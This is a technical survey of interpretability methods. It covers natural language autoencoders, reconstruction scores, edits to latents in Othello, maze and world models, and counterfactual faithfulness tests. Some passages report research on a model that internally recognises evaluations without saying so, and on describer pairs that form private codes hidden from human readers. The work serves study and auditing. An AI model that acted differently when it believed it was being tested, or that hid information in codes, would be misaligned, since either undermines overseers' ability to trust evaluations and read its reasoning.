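Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one such claim indirectly. Some descriptions of Opus 4.6's latents suggested that the model took its situation to be a test, even when its output never mentioned this. Anthropic reports that such descriptions appeared on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and on less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations with Claude. They became less common, or stayed equally common, when the researchers rewrote test questions to sound more like real requests. Steering the latents also shifted the descriptions in the expected direction. Something in the latents therefore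 distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that it could be a representation of artificial wording or of a benchmark's format, which the same changes would also affect, so the measurements don't show that the model believes it is being tested.

Bazzani and Mossing devised a test with a more certain answer. They gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again. If Qwen now answered correctly, the mark had misled it; if it gave the same wrong answer, it was simply mistaken. A judge then used descriptions of the latent at the final mark to decide which case applied. Scores rose early in training but stopped improving after the first 100 rounds, even though reconstruction continued to improve. None of the researchers'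 improvements to the describer raised the scores. The latent may contain little information about what Qwen would have done without the mark.

Some abilities declined even while reconstruction was improving. For cases when Qwen solved a mathematics problem without writing out its steps, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible technique. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that, because its word count is limited, the describer drops information that helps an auditor but has little effect on the vector.

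### Tests for hidden codes

Two models that train together can develop a private language. The describer might learn that a certain odd phrase makes the reconstructor produce a certain vector, whatever the phrase means in English. The text would then score well but mislead human readers.

Rewriting a description should destroy a code that depends on its exact wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow over training. Condensing descriptions to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but that also removes ordinary information. In Denamganaï's test on Qwen2.5-7B, a typical paraphrase by an outside model did 2.1 per cent as much damage as substituting a description from a different conversation. Shuffling the words did 15.2 per cent as much.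 But one in twenty paraphrases did over 25 per cent as much, and these could not be identified from their wording.

A describer can also copy its input, without using a code or interpreting the latent. Bazzani and Mossing found more copying when they gave a describer latents from 12 consecutive positions. Its longest copied runs averaged 11.2 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 2.8 for the ordinary describer. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the input, and no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the describer. Reports of FVE need this kind of baseline, because without it a score of 0.64 might look like evidence of successful description.

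Paraphrasing cannot expose a code that lies in the content of a description. If the describer always writes "red" when the latent contains "blue", the reconstructor can still recover "blue" from "crimson" or "rouge". Dingeto looked for such codes using small models and stories built from templates, so he knew exactly what each latent could contain. In all five runs of standard training, the describer made some false claims that the reconstruction depended on. To show that these claims were a private convention, he tested them on a reconstructor that had never trained with the describer. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims kept their influence. Swapping the reconstructor is therefore a stronger test than paraphrasing. This toy setting shows that the training allows such codes, but not that large describers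 use them.

### A describer that started on false statements

In 2026, researchers tested how much the truth of a description depends on the warm start. They used Anthropic's released code to train several describers on Qwen2.5-7B, changing only what Claude wrote for the warm start. They used 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in the original recipe. With the normal summaries, the pair reached an FVE of 0.70, slightly below the 0.75 Anthropic obtained with more data.

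For the main experiment, they told Claude to identify the important features of each text and then write nonsense that was related to them but entirely false. Claude wrote, for example, that the craft taught in a workshop on Latin American textile art came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. After the warm start, the pair trained on falsehoods had an FVE of 0.33, against 0.61 for the normal pair. Training on reconstruction then almost closed the gap, with final scores of 0.68 and 0.70.

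The descriptions did not become true during training. Claude Opus 4.8 checked the claims that each describer made about 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit for half-true ones. It judged 99.3 per cent of the claims from the describer with the false start to be implausible, which here meant false of the text. The normal describer was more accurate, but its share of true claims fell from 21 per cent after the warm start to 7.6 per cent at the end of training.

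| Describer | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that a few true fragments account for most of the reconstruction. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write only falsehoods, and the final paragraph of a description, which deals with that last word, matters far more for reconstruction than the others. In a side experiment that supports this explanation, a describer trained only on Claude's final paragraphs still reached an FVE of 0.67.

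The second explanation is that the false claims vary systematically with the text. If passages about exercise lead to false statements about exercise books, the reconstructor can learn that mention of a nonexistent exercise book indicates a passage about exercise. The false claims would work like the codes in Dingeto's stories, and paraphrasing them would not reveal this. Both mechanisms could operate together. Testing the false-start describer with an independent reconstructor would help to separate the two mechanisms, but nobody has done this.

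Two further experiments show that reconstruction training removes irrelevant statements efficiently. In the first, every summary in the warm start ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, after the Roman senator Cato. The describer learned to repeat the sentence, then stopped completely within the first 100 rounds of the main training. In the second, Claude worked a love of Carthage into each summary, for instance by comparing the structure of a list to the city's merchant networks. After 100 rounds, 9 per cent of descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 rounds 0.6 per cent did. Descriptions have a length limit, so words that don't help to identify the latent take up space that more informative words could use. False statements can survive the training as long as they help to identify the latent.

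Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and the training set was small too. The describer for Opus 4.6 made true claims far more often, so 7.6 per cent should not be taken as the method's general rate. But its FVE, 0.61, was lower than the Qwen describer's. A higher reconstruction score does not indicate truer descriptions, either across models or between the two describers in this experiment. Testing whether scale changes the result would require a false start on a larger model.

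### Using a describer on another model

Training a new describer for every model takes a lot of compute, so researchers have also tried existing describers on models they were not trained on. This works well when the model has changed only slightly. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on an original model lose little FVE on slightly retrained versions of it. In the Taboo tests in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, describers trained only on the base models named the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of the positions tested, across twelve retrained models.

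*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains a small adapter for each model to convert its latents into a form that one shared describer can read, even when the models come from different families. The shared describer was competitive with describers that explain only their own model. In ablations, the factual content depended on the adapter, while further training of the describer mainly improved how it carried out the task. In a smaller, informal experiment, a linear map from Qwen's latents to Gemma's was enough for Gemma's describer to produce plausible labels for 45 directions in Qwen's latent space.

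This is encouraging for agents without language, because a describer evidently does not have to be a copy of the system it reads. But Qwen and Gemma both learned from human text and probably represent many things in similar ways. A maze agent may share very little with either.

### Why description D can score higher than description A

A good reconstruction score shows that a description contains information that helps the particular reconstructor identify the latent. It doesn't show that the individual claims are true, and it doesn't specifically reward stating the latent's role correctly. In the grid world, description D, "it steps left to keep away from the lava", can score higher than description A, "it expects the door on the left and is heading there".

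For example, suppose the simplified latent from earlier has a third number, which is +1 if there is lava on the right and −1 if there isn't. Guessing the average now gives an error of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. A describer that writes like A reveals only the expected side of the door, which leaves an error of 2 and an FVE of 0.67. A describer that writes like D gives the agent's step and mentions lava whenever there is any. The agent's battery is well charged in all these cases, so it always steps towards the expected door, and the reconstructor can learn to infer "door left" from "steps left". Only the battery number is missing, so the FVE is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. The invented reason doesn't lower the FVE because the words in it, "left" and "lava", are accurate clues to the vector.

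A human reader lacks the reconstructor's training and reads D literally. As before, a latent edit that removes the lava would expose the error. Researchers can also edit a description, rebuild it as a vector and see whether the model's behaviour changes, but this test is separate from reconstruction and needs its own controls.

### What changes for an agent without language

When the model under study is a language model, both halves of the autoencoder start with an advantage. Reading the words "a passage about dogs" already puts a copy of the model into a state somewhat like the one that an actual passage about dogs produces. An agent trained on pixels and rewards has no state for the word "door", and nothing about the agent would tie that word to its ordinary meaning. If the training data allowed it, the describer and reconstructor could just as easily use "lava" to mean that the agent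 expects a door.

The warm start would then largely determine what the words mean, so it would need careful design. Scene captions are the obvious equivalent of Claude's summaries, but captions written from a picture of the whole board would teach the describer to write "the door is on the right" in states where the agent still expects it on the left. The false-start experiment suggests that reconstruction training might never correct such an error. Captions based on the agent's own history of observations would be safer. Agents with planted beliefs would be better still, because the captions could state the known content of the latent.

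One advantage of such agents is that their developers usually control the simulator, so they can check every claim about the scene automatically and produce as many hidden door moves as they need. They could compare reconstructions from two descriptions that differ only in "left" and "right", using a reconstructor that was not trained with the describer. Overall distance would be a coarse measure of the difference, as Denamganaï's near ties show. They could instead use a probe for the door's expected position to find the relevant direction in the latent, then measure the reconstruction error along that direction alone.

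Developers who still control the agent's training could train it to keep chosen facts easy to read from the latent. Dingeto did this with small language models by adding output layers that had to predict the facts from the latent. On the language model Pythia-160M, a new probe then gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher score than a false one 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without the extra training. Developers could train a maze agent in the same way to predict where it last saw the door, then check descriptions against a new probe. The method covers only the facts they thought to include, and it changes the agent, so the results might not hold for the original.

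## Editing the latent and comparing text with behaviour

An investigator can test whether an agent acts on the content that a description names by changing that content in the latent and checking whether the description and the behaviour change together. A reconstruction score cannot show this. Since 2022, researchers have made such edits in game-playing networks, agents and world models, with results ranging from almost no effect to 99 per cent success. They have rarely run a describer on the edited latents, and the known cases of this come from language models.

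### One edit, two comparisons

The investigator first has to find where the latent carries a variable, such as the side on which the agent expects the door. A simple method is to average the latents from many states in which the agent expects the door on the right, do the same for the left, and subtract:

v = mean(z | door right) − mean(z | door left)

The two sets of states should match in everything else, or v will also include those differences. The edited latent is z* = z + αv, where α sets the strength of the edit. In the two-number latent from the previous section, where +2 stands for "door left" and −2 for "door right", v = (−4, 0). An edit with α = 1 turns (2, 0) into (−2, 0) and leaves the battery number unchanged.

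The agent then acts from z*, and the describer receives the same z*. Comparing both results with the unedited run puts the causal-abstraction criterion into practice. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Behaviour changes as expected | Behaviour stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Text changes as expected** | The description tracks content that the agent uses | The describer reads the edited content, but the agent does not act on it at this step |
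| **Text stays the same** | The describer misses content that the agent uses, or gets its text from elsewhere | The edit may have failed, so the result says little about the describer |

If an edit changes the description but not the agent's behaviour, the description may still be true. For example, if an edit lowers the grid agent's battery level from 60 to 50, a describer that now reports 50 is right, even though the agent still steps left.

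### A score for 100 edits

Suppose an investigator makes 100 edits that should all change the agent's action, with these results:

| | Behaviour changes | Behaviour stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Text changes** | 48 | 12 |
| **Text stays the same** | 16 | 24 |

Text and behaviour agree in 48 + 24 = 72 cases. This figure is too generous, because edits that are too weak to do anything also count as agreement. Leaving out the 24 cases in which nothing changed gives

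consistency = 48 / (48 + 12 + 16) = 0.63

A describer that changed its text in 60 randomly chosen cases would coincide with a change in behaviour in about 38 of them and score 0.45, so 0.63 is better than chance but not by a wide margin. Reporting the two kinds of error separately also helps. The describer's text changed after 48 of the 64 edits that redirected the agent (75 per cent), and 48 of its 60 changes of text came with a change in behaviour (80 per cent).

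### From "door left" to "door right"

In the grid example, suppose the lava is two squares away, so one step to the right is safe. After the edit from "door left" to "door right", the agent steps right. A describer that gave description A before the edit should now give "it expects the door on the right and is heading there".

A describer that only looks at the board gives description B, "the door is on the right", both before and after the edit. Someone who read only the second description would mark it correct, because the edit happens to match the door's true position. The investigator therefore has to compare the two descriptions, or edit the latent so that the agent expects the door straight ahead, in which case a description based on the board would be wrong.

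Description C, "it is about to step left", changes to "it is about to step right" and passes the test. Distinguishing C from A requires an edit that changes the agent's expectation but not its action, such as moving the expected door from two squares away on the left to five. The agent still steps left, so only a describer that reads the expectation can report the new distance.

A describer that makes up reasons to fit the action can also pass, by replacing the lava in description D with some reason for going right. As before, removing the lava from the original latent exposes such a describer. If it still cites the lava, it did not get the lava from the latent. If it now gives a different reason for the same step, its first reason was wrong.

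### Board edits in Othello-GPT

The best-known edits are to a network that plays Othello. Players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must enclose a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on lists of legal moves. They trained it only to predict which moves could come next, without showing it a board, but probes could still read the state of each square from its latents, with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent.

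To test whether the network used this board, they changed the latent in small steps until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They repeated the edit at every later layer because those layers also draw on unedited information from earlier moves, which would otherwise partly undo the change. Then they checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the edited board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler method. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was over 99 per cent accurate, and adding a single vector at each layer was enough to flip a disc. In 1,000 cases, they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board and counted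 the moves it wrongly included or left out. Without an edit, there were 2.72 errors per case on average. The earlier method reduced this to 0.12, and adding vectors reduced it to 0.10.

Later work confirmed that such networks represent the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they had learned very similar board features. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites evidence that the board can be read even from a single-layer network. Under slightly different game rules, however, being able to read the board does not guarantee being able to edit it.

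### When a probe reads the edit but the prediction stays put

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same network on standard Othello and on three simplified versions, then flipped single discs in its latents. One of their methods uses a linear probe f(z) = Wz + b, which reads the board s from the latent. To make the probe read a new board s*, they add the smallest change that will do so, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W:

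z* = z + αW⁺(s* − f(z))

They also trained an "inverse map", a network that produces a whole latent from a board, and overwrote the original latent with its output. Their edit index compares the new prediction with the correct predictions for the edited and unedited boards. It is +1 if the prediction matches the one for the edited board and −1 if it matches the one for the unedited board.

| Rules | Probe skill (1 = perfect) | Edit index, linear probe | Edit index, inverse map |
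|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Simpler placement, discs flip | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Simpler placement, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

In the last version, the probe decodes the board perfectly, but the edits have no effect. Without flipping, each square only ever holds one colour, so the network never has to represent colour separately from position.

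The researchers found a similar gap in Rayworld, a simulated world in which two discs move at constant speed and the network receives only a one-dimensional view of them. The discs' positions and speeds were easy to read from the latent (a skill of 0.87). With α = 1, the edit made the linear probe read a disc's new position exactly, as the formula guarantees, but the predicted view did not change. The inverse map worked, with an index of +0.59. Brodjian and colleagues suspect that the network has no map of where the discs are and gradually builds the next view from recent ones, and that the inverse map works by writing a partly built version of that view into the latent.

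A describer could behave like the probe, with its text changing from "the disc is on the left" to "the disc is on the right" while the network's prediction stayed the same. Training can narrow the gap. In a version of Rayworld with eight rays, the index for the linear probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55 when the network had to predict views from viewpoints it did not know in advance. Neither the Othello studies nor the Rayworld experiments tested a text description.

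### Edits to agents

In agents, an edit should change a whole course of action. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini and colleagues (2023) found eleven channels in a trained policy that tracked the location of its goal. They could partly redirect the agent by changing the values in those channels. They also found that the policy represented the goal redundantly.

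Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban agent's internal state to send it along a longer route, which worked in 90 to 99 per cent of cases. At every step, they added the vector for "the agent will never step here" at each square of the short route. They also added the vector for the desired direction at the first square of the long route until the agent had stepped onto it. They used 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for the routes of boxes, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route.

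In the examples shown, a probe applied after the edit decodes a new plan along the long route, and the agent follows it. This comes closest to a comparison of text and behaviour in this work, although the probe produces arrows instead of sentences. Neither study tested a written description, so they show that goals and plans can be edited in agents without language, but not that any describer would report the change.

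### Edits to world models and video models

In a world model, an edited latent should also lead to the right future, not just the right next frame. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, tested this on a small recurrent model with a 192-number latent, which predicts the motion of two colliding discs. They edited a disc's velocity once, changing the latent along only four directions, then ran the model for 12 steps with no further input. Its predictions followed the simulator's altered future closely enough to meet criteria fixed in advance, and the velocity edits passed comparisons with random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. Edits to a disc's position failed those comparisons.

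The model was trained on altered trajectories, which probably made it easier to edit than an ordinary agent. Dreamer agents also have a recurrent latent and learn to act inside their own world model, but apparently no one has published an edit of this kind on one.

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, edited the latents of IRIS, a world model that predicts Atari games frame by frame. In Breakout, the further Zhang pushed the latents along probe directions for the ball and paddle, the more the predictions changed, with correlations of about 0.97. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. The evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest, because a larger push in almost any direction that affects the output will change it more. Zhang measured the size of the change but not whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place, and reported no comparison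 with random directions.

Studies of video models measure success differently. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) chose random seeds for which a video generator made a ball roll left, then edited the latents towards "right" and counted how often the ball changed direction. In every model tested, the ball changed direction much more often than in the control. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) edited a representation of the direction of motion and checked the result with a fresh probe, which shows that the latent changed but not that the model's output did. Like the Atari work, both studies test directions in the latent and have no sentences to compare.

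### Steering Claude towards the idea of a test

Researchers rarely test text descriptions of language models this way either. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists eleven studies that score a description by how well a second model can use it to predict a model component's activity, but only three that use interventions.

In their test-awareness study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did read the text after an edit. They took the difference between Claude Opus 4.6's latents on a prompt saying it was being tested and those on a matched prompt, and used it as a steering vector. They added this vector at every layer while the model answered questions from six evaluations, at a strength of +0.1 or −0.1, where 1.0 is the average length of a latent at the model's middle layer.

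A transcript counted as test-aware if at least one of the descriptions taken at 50 random points in its answer referred to a test. The share of test-aware transcripts rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering on all six evaluations, including those on which the model never mentioned a test in its answers.

The describer evidently responds to the direction that the researchers added. But because they added it to the latents the describer read, the same result could occur even if the model made no use of the direction. Evidence about behaviour comes from a separate analysis of nine safety evaluations. Six of them showed almost no sign of test awareness even before steering. On the other three, stronger negative steering reduced both the descriptions that mentioned a test and the model's own remarks about being tested, so text and behaviour changed together. However, such remarks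 are only one of the behaviours that a belief about being tested might affect.

### Making the edit through the words

A natural language autoencoder has a reconstructor that turns text back into a latent, so an investigator can edit a latent by editing its description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed words in a description, reconstructed one latent from the old text and another from the new, and added the difference between them to the original latent.

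The researchers tried this on a rhyming couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends with "rabbit". The descriptions already mentioned a rabbit at the end of the first line, before the model had written the second. In the descriptions, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

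This shows that the rebuilt vectors carry information the model uses, but it is weaker evidence that the model had planned "rabbit". Adding a "mouse" vector might make the model write "mouse" even if the latent contained no plan. A useful check would be to remove "rabbit" without adding another animal and see whether the model still prefers that rhyme.

A second experiment avoids part of this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model almost always gave an even number although the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and steered the model with the result at a single point in the instructions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edited words did not mention odd numbers, so the edit was not simply promoting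 a word. However, the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and does not appear to replicate through the public interface.

### Vectors that the agent never meets

An edit can produce a latent that would never arise in normal use, and the agent's response to it may reveal little about how the agent usually works. The describer's text may also be wrong for such a latent, because the describer was trained only on ordinary ones.

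Unusual states do not always make edits fail. In standard Othello, Brodjian and colleagues found that edits succeeded even when no legal game could produce the edited board. In a version with simpler placement and flipping, the inverse map did somewhat worse on such boards (+0.61, against +0.78 for reachable ones). An unreachable board is not quite the same as an unusual vector, though, since a network may combine familiar features in a new way.

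The safest edits copy values from real episodes. For the grid agent, the investigator could copy the part of the latent that encodes the door's position from an episode in which the agent saw the door on the right. The copied part and the rest of the latent may still form a new combination, so it helps to measure how far the edited latent lies from the nearest real ones. The describer should also give similar answers for the edited latent and for real "door right" latents. Small edits are safer too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a strength of 0.1 because the model's answers generally stayed coherent at that level.

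### Pathways that the agent does not normally use

An edit can also change behaviour by a route that plays no part in normal operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Suppose a latent contains three numbers:

- a is +1 when the agent expects the door on the left and −1 when it expects it on the right, but the policy never reads a.
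- b is always 0 in ordinary episodes, but the policy would step right if b fell below −0.5.
- c also holds the expected side of the door, and is the number the policy normally uses.

An investigator edits the latent along the direction that weights a and b equally, setting a + b to its value from a "door right" episode. This lowers a + b from 1 to −1. The edit splits the change evenly, so (a, b) goes from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the agent steps right. The direction seems to carry the agent's expectation, but the policy ignores the information in a, and the agent moved because of b, which has nothing to do with the door. A describer that reads a might change its text at the same time, making the text and behaviour look perfectly consistent.

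Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that, under this definition, even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions, and that the examples found in practice came from the way the experiments were trained and evaluated. The dispute is partly about what an explanation should be. Either way, the example suggests copying the parts of a direction separately as a control. In the example, copying a alone leaves the action unchanged, and so does copying b alone, because b is 0 in both episodes. Measuring how much b varies in ordinary episodes would also show that it is normally inactive.

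### Information stored in more than one place

When an edit to the latent doesn't change behaviour, the agent may be using another copy of the same information. If the describer reads the edited copy while the policy reads the other, a faithful description would appear inconsistent with the agent's behaviour.

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, edits using only one to five directions left an average error of more than 50 degrees in the direction of motion, while edits using about 20 reduced it to about 12 degrees. Nanda and colleagues found hints of another kind of redundancy in Othello. Late in a game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests a shortcut. Edits to the board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network probably used both the shortcut and the board.

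As a control, the investigator can replace the grid agent's whole latent with one from a "door right" episode. If this makes the agent step right but an edit along a single direction doesn't, the rest of the latent must also encode the door's position. The investigator can then add directions to the edit until a new probe can no longer decode the old position. The timing of the edit also matters, because a recurrent agent updates its latent at every step and may restore the old value from an unedited copy.

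### Random edits of equal size

Any sufficiently large edit to the latent can disrupt an agent or change a describer's text, so researchers compare each edit with random edits of the same magnitude. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) applies this control to a trained policy. It checks whether an edit towards a new internal state changes the action as the task's rules predict, and compares the result with that of an edit in a random direction.

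One random vector isn't enough as a control. In the Sokoban experiments, random vectors sent the agent down the long route about 30 per cent of the time on average, but the standard deviation across five vectors was 33 to 38 percentage points, depending on the layer, so some must have done this often and others hardly ever.

Random edits can also be too weak a control. In a latent of 512 numbers, a random direction typically overlaps with any chosen direction by only about 1/√512, or 4 per cent, so a random edit will barely change the variables that the agent uses. A stricter control moves the latent by the same distance but changes a real variable that should not matter, such as the colour of a wall in the grid world. The describer should then report the new colour if asked, but its account of the door should not change, and neither should the agent's next step.

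## Changing what the description mentions and what it omits

If a description correctly gives the reasons for an action, changing a factor it cites should change the action. If changing a factor it omits also changes the action, the description has missed something. Investigators can change these factors in the latent, using the controls from the previous section, or in the agent's surroundings. Researchers developed such tests on language models and have begun to apply the idea to driving policies that write out their reasoning. All of these systems process words, so it is still unclear how well the tests work on a maze agent.

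### Two kinds of error

The grid agent steps left because it expects the door there, and it would turn back to its charger if its battery were low. Suppose an investigator alters four factors, one at a time:

| Alteration | What the agent does | Given as a reason in A | Given as a reason in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected door moves from left to straight ahead | steps straight ahead | yes | no |
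| Battery falls from 60 to 10 | turns back to its charger | no | no |
| Lava disappears | steps left | no | yes |
| Walls change colour | steps left | no | no |

The door and the battery matter here, while the lava and the wall colour do not. Two scores measure how well a description's reasons match these results:

precision = (mentioned factors that matter) / (all mentioned factors)

recall = (mentioned factors that matter) / (all factors that matter)

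Description A, "it expects the door on the left and is heading there", has a precision of 1/1 and a recall of 1/2. Description D, "it steps left to keep away from the lava", has a precision of 0/1 and a recall of 0/2. Removing the lava refutes D because the lava, the only reason D gives, makes no difference. Lowering the battery shows that A leaves out a reason, but it doesn't make A false. Description C, "it is about to step left", gives no reasons, so its recall is 0 and its precision is undefined. A describer judged on precision alone could score well by rarely giving reasons.

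Recall is harder to measure than precision because the description lists the factors needed to test its precision, but testers have to think of the factors it omits. If nobody thinks of the battery, A's measured recall is 1. The size of the alteration also matters, since lowering the battery from 60 to 50 would change nothing.

An alteration also has to change the factor that the description names. Description A is about where the agent expects the door to be. If the investigator moves the real door while it is out of view, the agent's expectation stays the same, so the agent still steps left and A may wrongly seem refuted. To change the expectation, the investigator has to rerun the episode so that the agent sees the door in a different place, or edit the latent.

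Testing one factor at a time can miss redundant causes. Suppose there is also a coin to the left, and either the coin or the door would be enough to make the agent go left. Removing just one of them leaves the step unchanged, so neither seems to matter until both are removed.

### Long descriptions and small effects

A describer can raise its recall by writing more. A description that listed all four factors in the table as reasons would have a recall of 1, but its precision would be 2/4. A describer rewarded for recall alone would learn to list everything on the board, and a reader could not tell from the description which items mattered.

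Counting factors also ignores how much each one matters. Suppose the policy is slightly random and the lava has a tiny influence after all. The agent normally steps left with a probability of 0.95. This falls to 0.05 when the expected door moves, to 0.15 when the battery is low and to 0.93 when the lava disappears, and it stays at 0.95 when the walls change colour. If any change in probability counts as influence, the lava now matters, and D's precision rises from 0 to 1.

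Weighting each factor by its effect avoids this. The effects are 0.90, 0.80, 0.02 and 0, totalling 1.72. A's single reason accounts for 52 per cent of the total (0.90/1.72), and D's for about 1 per cent. An effect as small as the lava's is also hard to detect, because with 30 runs of each version, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, three times the effect.

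### Planted hints and inserted words

The first such tests on language models mostly looked for omissions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted hints in questions, such as a suggested answer. Models often changed their answer to fit the hint, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned it. Because the researchers had planted the hint, they knew one factor the explanation should include.

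In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova and colleagues inserted words that changed a model's prediction and checked whether its new explanation mentioned them. A model can pass this test by repeating the whole input in its explanation. In *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), Siegel and colleagues instead measured the correlation between how much an insertion shifts the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentions the inserted words. A model that always repeats the whole input gets no credit on this measure, because its mentions do not vary with the size of the shift.

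On the four effects above, this measure gives a correlation of 0.64 for A and −0.56 for D. A description that mentioned both the door and the battery would score almost 1. Four alterations to one state are far too few for a real test, but the measure ranks the descriptions in the right order.

### Causes that nobody planted

A hint test covers one conspicuous factor chosen by the researchers. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for the causes of odd behaviour that arose on its own. The researchers collected 30 responses from a language model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out unexpected behaviours and investigated each one by editing the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways. It collected 30 new responses to each version, and another model counted how often the behaviour still occurred.

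A user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving it as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses was wrong. With "upper" and "lower", 57 per cent of responses were wrong, and with "range" and "offset", 20 per cent were. Removing all the surrounding code made no real difference. The misleading names evidently caused the errors, and names that suggested limits more strongly caused more of them.

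Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims were also plausible, because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying.

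The researchers then tested whether descriptions of the model's latents help a reader tell true claims from false ones. The reader, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the conversation and the claim. In some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a latent down into features with short labels. Each score below is the probability that the reader rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores cover 1,294 claims about Gemma. The researchers repeated the test with two other models as readers.

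| Reader | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any reader, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. Letting Opus consult the tools more often did not help, and the result was the same for claims about Qwen3-8B. The readers could not edit the prompt or the latents, since that would have amounted to running the experiment. Nobody knows how high a perfect reader could score, because some effects may be impossible to predict.

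### How the descriptions misled the reader

Two cases from earlier runs of the study show that a description can mislead by what it mentions and by what it omits. In the first, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default value for an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned generating examples of famous streamers, so the reader concluded that the default value did not matter. As with the lava in D, the descriptions gave a plausible but wrong reason.

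In the second case, Gemma had to write a short introduction for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". It invented a story about the actor's secret charity work. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity story, but the description of the latent at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television programme. The reader inferred from the omission that the word did not matter.

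This seems to have happened often. When the autoencoder's descriptions changed the reader's answer, the reader usually switched to predicting that the edit would have no effect. The reader's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent for edits that did change the behaviour and rose from 74 to 81 per cent for edits that did not. An overall score would hide these opposite changes, so it makes sense to report accuracy separately for the two kinds of edit.

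### In the latent, or a cause of the outcome

The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited factor and the behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 claims about edits that changed Gemma's behaviour. For only 3 of these claims (0.6 per cent), at least one description the reader had consulted stated that the factor caused the behaviour. Checking the descriptions at every position in the conversation raised the share to only 1.2 per cent.

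Vaguer clues were more common, appearing for 47 per cent of the true claims, but they also appeared for 30 per cent of the false ones. Adding them to the reader's estimates improved its score by only 0.001. A language model made these judgements, so the figures are approximate, but they suggest that the descriptions mostly report what is in the latent and leave the reader to guess what affected the outcome.

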